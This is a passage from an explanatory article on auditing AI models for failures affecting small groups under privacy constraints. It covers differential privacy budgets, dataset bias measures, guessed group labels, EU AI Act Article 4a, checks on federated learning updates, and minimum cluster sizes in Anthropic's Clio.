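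The hospital could instead split the patients into the 40 combinations of sex, age band and race. Each patient is in exactly one combination, so the hospital can use the whole ε = 1 for each of the 40 results. It can then add up combinations to get results for women or for any age band, which is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget. The noise also adds up. The number of correct answers for women comes from 20 combinations and has a noise of about 6.3 patients, compared with 4.2 under the split budget, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point among 2,500 women. A racial group, which comes from ten combinations, gets about the same noise either way.

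In exchange, the hospital learns about groups such as older women of one race, with noise of only 1.4 patients per group. This noise rarely prevents a usable result, but no method can give one for a group with three test patients.

If the hospital tests the same patients every month at ε = 1, simple addition gives ε = 12 after a year, above the level at which Ponomareva and colleagues stop treating the guarantee as evidence of anonymity. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would leave ε = 1/12 for each audit and raise the noise for 50 patients to 34 points. Tighter accounting would help somewhat. Testing new patients each month would solve the problem, since each would contribute only once, but a hospital may not see 50 new patients a month from a small group. It might do better to audit that group once a year, using all of the group's available patients.

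### Measuring unfairness in the data

Some auditors cannot see the records and can only request noisy statistics. The least plausible answers are then those about small groups. Vologdin and colleagues queried the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, at ε = 1 for the median score on a reoffending risk scale. For people with one type of charge, the answer was −6.3, although the true median was close to 2.

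They propose checking how unfair the data are before relying on such answers. Their test is whether an outcome, such as a high income, is statistically independent of a trait such as sex. They measure departures from independence in three ways:

- the distance between the actual mix of traits and outcomes and the mix that independence would produce;
- an estimate of how many records someone would have to add or delete to make the two independent;
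- the combined contribution of the 500 records that add most to the dependence.

On the 1994 income data, with ε = 1, they found:

| Relationship tested | Distance from independence | Records to change | Contribution of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and income | 0.015 | 4,574 | 0.175 |
| Race and income | 0.002 | 1,228 | 0.053 |

Vologdin and colleagues conclude that income bias is stronger by sex than by race. In the noisy data, 30.4% of men and 11.0% of women had high incomes, a gap of 19 points. The largest gap between racial groups was 14 points, between 26.1% and 11.8%. The gap by sex is about 1.4 times as large, yet the bias by sex is at least three times as large on every measure.

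Group size explains much of the difference. The distance measure builds on total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals

$$\sum_g w_g\,\lvert r_g-r\rvert$$

where w_g is group g's share of the data, r_g its rate of the outcome and r the overall rate. If men and women each make up half the data and are 10 points above and below the average, the distance is 0.10. If a group makes up 1% of the data and is 20 points below the average, the distance is about 0.004. A dataset can therefore look almost fair by this measure while one small group does very badly, so an auditor who cares about such groups still needs a separate result for each.

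Small groups also make some of the measures noisier. The noise on the top-500 measure grows as the smallest group shrinks, and it was particularly high on a dataset of 1,000 patients. The published values are averages over ten runs, which reduces the noise. A real auditor would get a noisier answer from a single run and would need ten runs to match that averaging.

Measuring the data cannot replace testing the model. Vologdin and colleagues trained several private models on the same income records at ε = 10 and compared how often each predicted a high income for men and for women. The gap was 3 to 6 points for random forests and 20 to 23 for neural networks. The forests' small gap is not very reassuring, because their accuracy of about 78% is barely better than that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which would have no gap. Measures of the data also do not account for bias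 in how the data were collected, so they cannot identify a group that hardly appears in the records.

### Missing group labels

All of these calculations require the auditor to know each person's group. Cresswell points out that checking fairness usually means collecting sensitive traits such as age, gender or race, and that storing them exposes people to leaks and hacks. A hospital that never recorded race, or deleted it to protect patients, cannot compare racial groups.

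Guessing group labels, for instance from names or postcodes, works badly for small groups. Suppose group B is 2% of patients, the model is 90% accurate for group A and 80% for group B, and the guesses are right for 95% of the people in each group. Of every 10,000 patients, the auditor correctly assigns 190 to group B but also wrongly assigns 490 from group A, so 72% of the patients labeled as group B are actually in group A. The measured accuracy for group B is then 87.2%, and the measured gap between the groups is 2.8 points instead of 10. This assumes that the guessing errors are independent of the model's errors. If the model fails most often for people whose names are hard to classify, the measured gap could be further off.

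### What European law allows

European law treats race, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, with extra restrictions on their use. Age and sex are not on the list, so an audit by race faces a legal hurdle that an audit by sex does not. (The health records in a medical test set are a special category in any case.)

The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission's conditions matter for private audits, but the effects in the right-hand column are an interpretation of the wording, not official guidance.

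| Condition | Likely effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | The hospital has to show that artificial records fall short, which is likeliest for small groups |
| Modern security and privacy protection, including pseudonyms | Secure aggregation or DP could form part of it |
| No other party receives the data or gains access to them | An outside auditor may get only totals, or may have to send its tests to the hospital |
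| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | The next audit may need new labels |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | The hospital has to justify the audit before it knows what the audit will find |

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test.

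Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias, but states that the newly covered ones have no duty to do so. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, though later than the Act first planned. It begins on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices. Even then, the rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also relax some requirements for products whose own safety rules give equal protection, and has until August 2027 to set out which. It is therefore still undecided how much of the bias duty will apply to a diagnostic model.

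Under the amendment, national bodies that enforce equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation that the AI Act requires. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. This helps only if the documents contain results by group. They would not show how a hospital's model performs on a minority if the hospital never tested it on that group.

If the law treats a model as personal data, even handing it to an auditor counts as processing personal data. AEPD and its EU counterpart advise deciding case by case, by asking whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training set from the model. They refer developers to a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. A small ε for each patient is good evidence that extraction would fail. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence, so whether the model is personal data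 might depend on how often a person's details occurred in the training text.

These rules may change again. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 EU member states agreed their position on a further package that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The package was not yet law.

### Which hospital is failing?

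AEPD and its EU counterpart point out that in federated learning, nobody can check the training data as a whole or compare one client's records with another's. Test patients alone cannot solve this problem. The agencies suggest that the server check indirectly, by asking clients for statistics about their data, measuring how far each client's model moves during training, or adding one client's update to the shared model and seeing whether the model's predictions improve.

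The last two checks require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Suppose a shared model gets worse for patients over 80 after one round of training with ten hospitals. The server has only the sum of the updates, so an auditor cannot tell from it which hospital's update caused the decline, or whether the cause was a fault at one site or a real difference between patients. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop a client from sending a malformed update.

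There are still good reasons to hide the updates. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) tells organisations to assess the risk that an attacker observes a single client's update or watches how the model changes over time.

Cryptographic methods allow some checks on updates that stay hidden. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove a fact about a hidden number without revealing the number, so a hospital can prove that the length (norm) of its update is within a set limit. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) proposes a system in which the server can complete the sum even if some clients cheat. It takes three rounds of communication, while an earlier protocol needed 9 to 13 for about a thousand clients. A dishonest client can still send any false update within the permitted range. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), on detecting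 faults in water systems, states that existing proofs check the updates or the server's arithmetic, and that none checks whether a client's own data are valid.

Proofs can also reveal new information. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a way to confirm that only eligible clients take part, but the method shows which of them joined each round. If a clinic treats one community, this could disclose that the community's data was used in training.

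*SLVR* (2025) goes beyond a fixed size limit by running two checks on encrypted or hidden values, so that nobody sees an individual update. An update passes the size check if its length is below a multiple of the median length. The accuracy check tests the client's model on validation data from other clients and compares its accuracy with that of the previous shared model.

Both checks target attackers but could also penalise an honest clinic with unusual patients. Suppose nine hospitals send updates of length 1 and the clinic sends one of length 3, because the shared model fits its patients badly. The median is 1, so the clinic's update would exceed a limit of twice the median and fail. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes systems that give large updates less weight or discard them, which would leave the clinic's patients with little or no influence in that round. An update that helps those patients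 could also look useless or harmful in the accuracy check, because the other hospitals' validation data may include hardly anyone like them. An auditor should therefore ask how often each client's updates fail such checks, as well as whether the checks exist.

A federation can also use secure aggregation to audit the shared model for group failures. Each hospital tests the model on its own patients and submits the number of patients and errors in each group. If ten hospitals each have five patients from a small group, the combined result covers 50 patients without revealing any single hospital's figures to the server.

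If the hospitals also want DP, the error in the total depends on how they add the noise. When each adds enough for ε = 1 on its own, the noise in the total is 4.5 patients, or 8.9 percentage points of accuracy for the 50. If each adds a small share that sums to the noise of a single release, the noise is 2.8 points, but the hospitals then depend on one another to add their shares. Either way, the total cannot show that the model fails at one hospital and works at the others. Each hospital has to check its own results for that, and it can learn very little from five patients.

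### General models in use

The developer of a general chatbot has plenty of conversations to study but seldom knows which groups its users belong to, and reading the conversations would invade users' privacy. In 2024, Anthropic described one approach, a tool called Clio that has a language model summarise conversations and group similar ones into clusters. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations so that no reported topic identifies one person.

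A minimum cluster size protects people in small groups but can also hide harm to them. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong dosage advice to 1% of the people who ask about medicines, whatever their language, and the auditing tool drops clusters with fewer than 100 users. In a language with a million such users, 10,000 people get wrong advice and the problem is easy to see. If a language has only 5,000, the tool drops the cluster because it contains just 50 affected people. Merging small clusters into a broader one, such as medical questions in all languages, would keep the 50 conversations but lose the fact that they share a language.

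Collecting conversations over a longer period would help but would cause a delay. For counts alone, adding DP noise would be less restrictive than requiring a minimum size. At ε = 1, a count of affected users has noise of about 1.4 people if each user counts once, so a problem affecting 50 users would be clear. The developer would have to choose the languages and the type of failure in advance, because a category that appears only when someone falls into it reveals that person's presence. The developer could also write medical questions in the smaller language and test the chatbot on them directly, which requires no user conversations.
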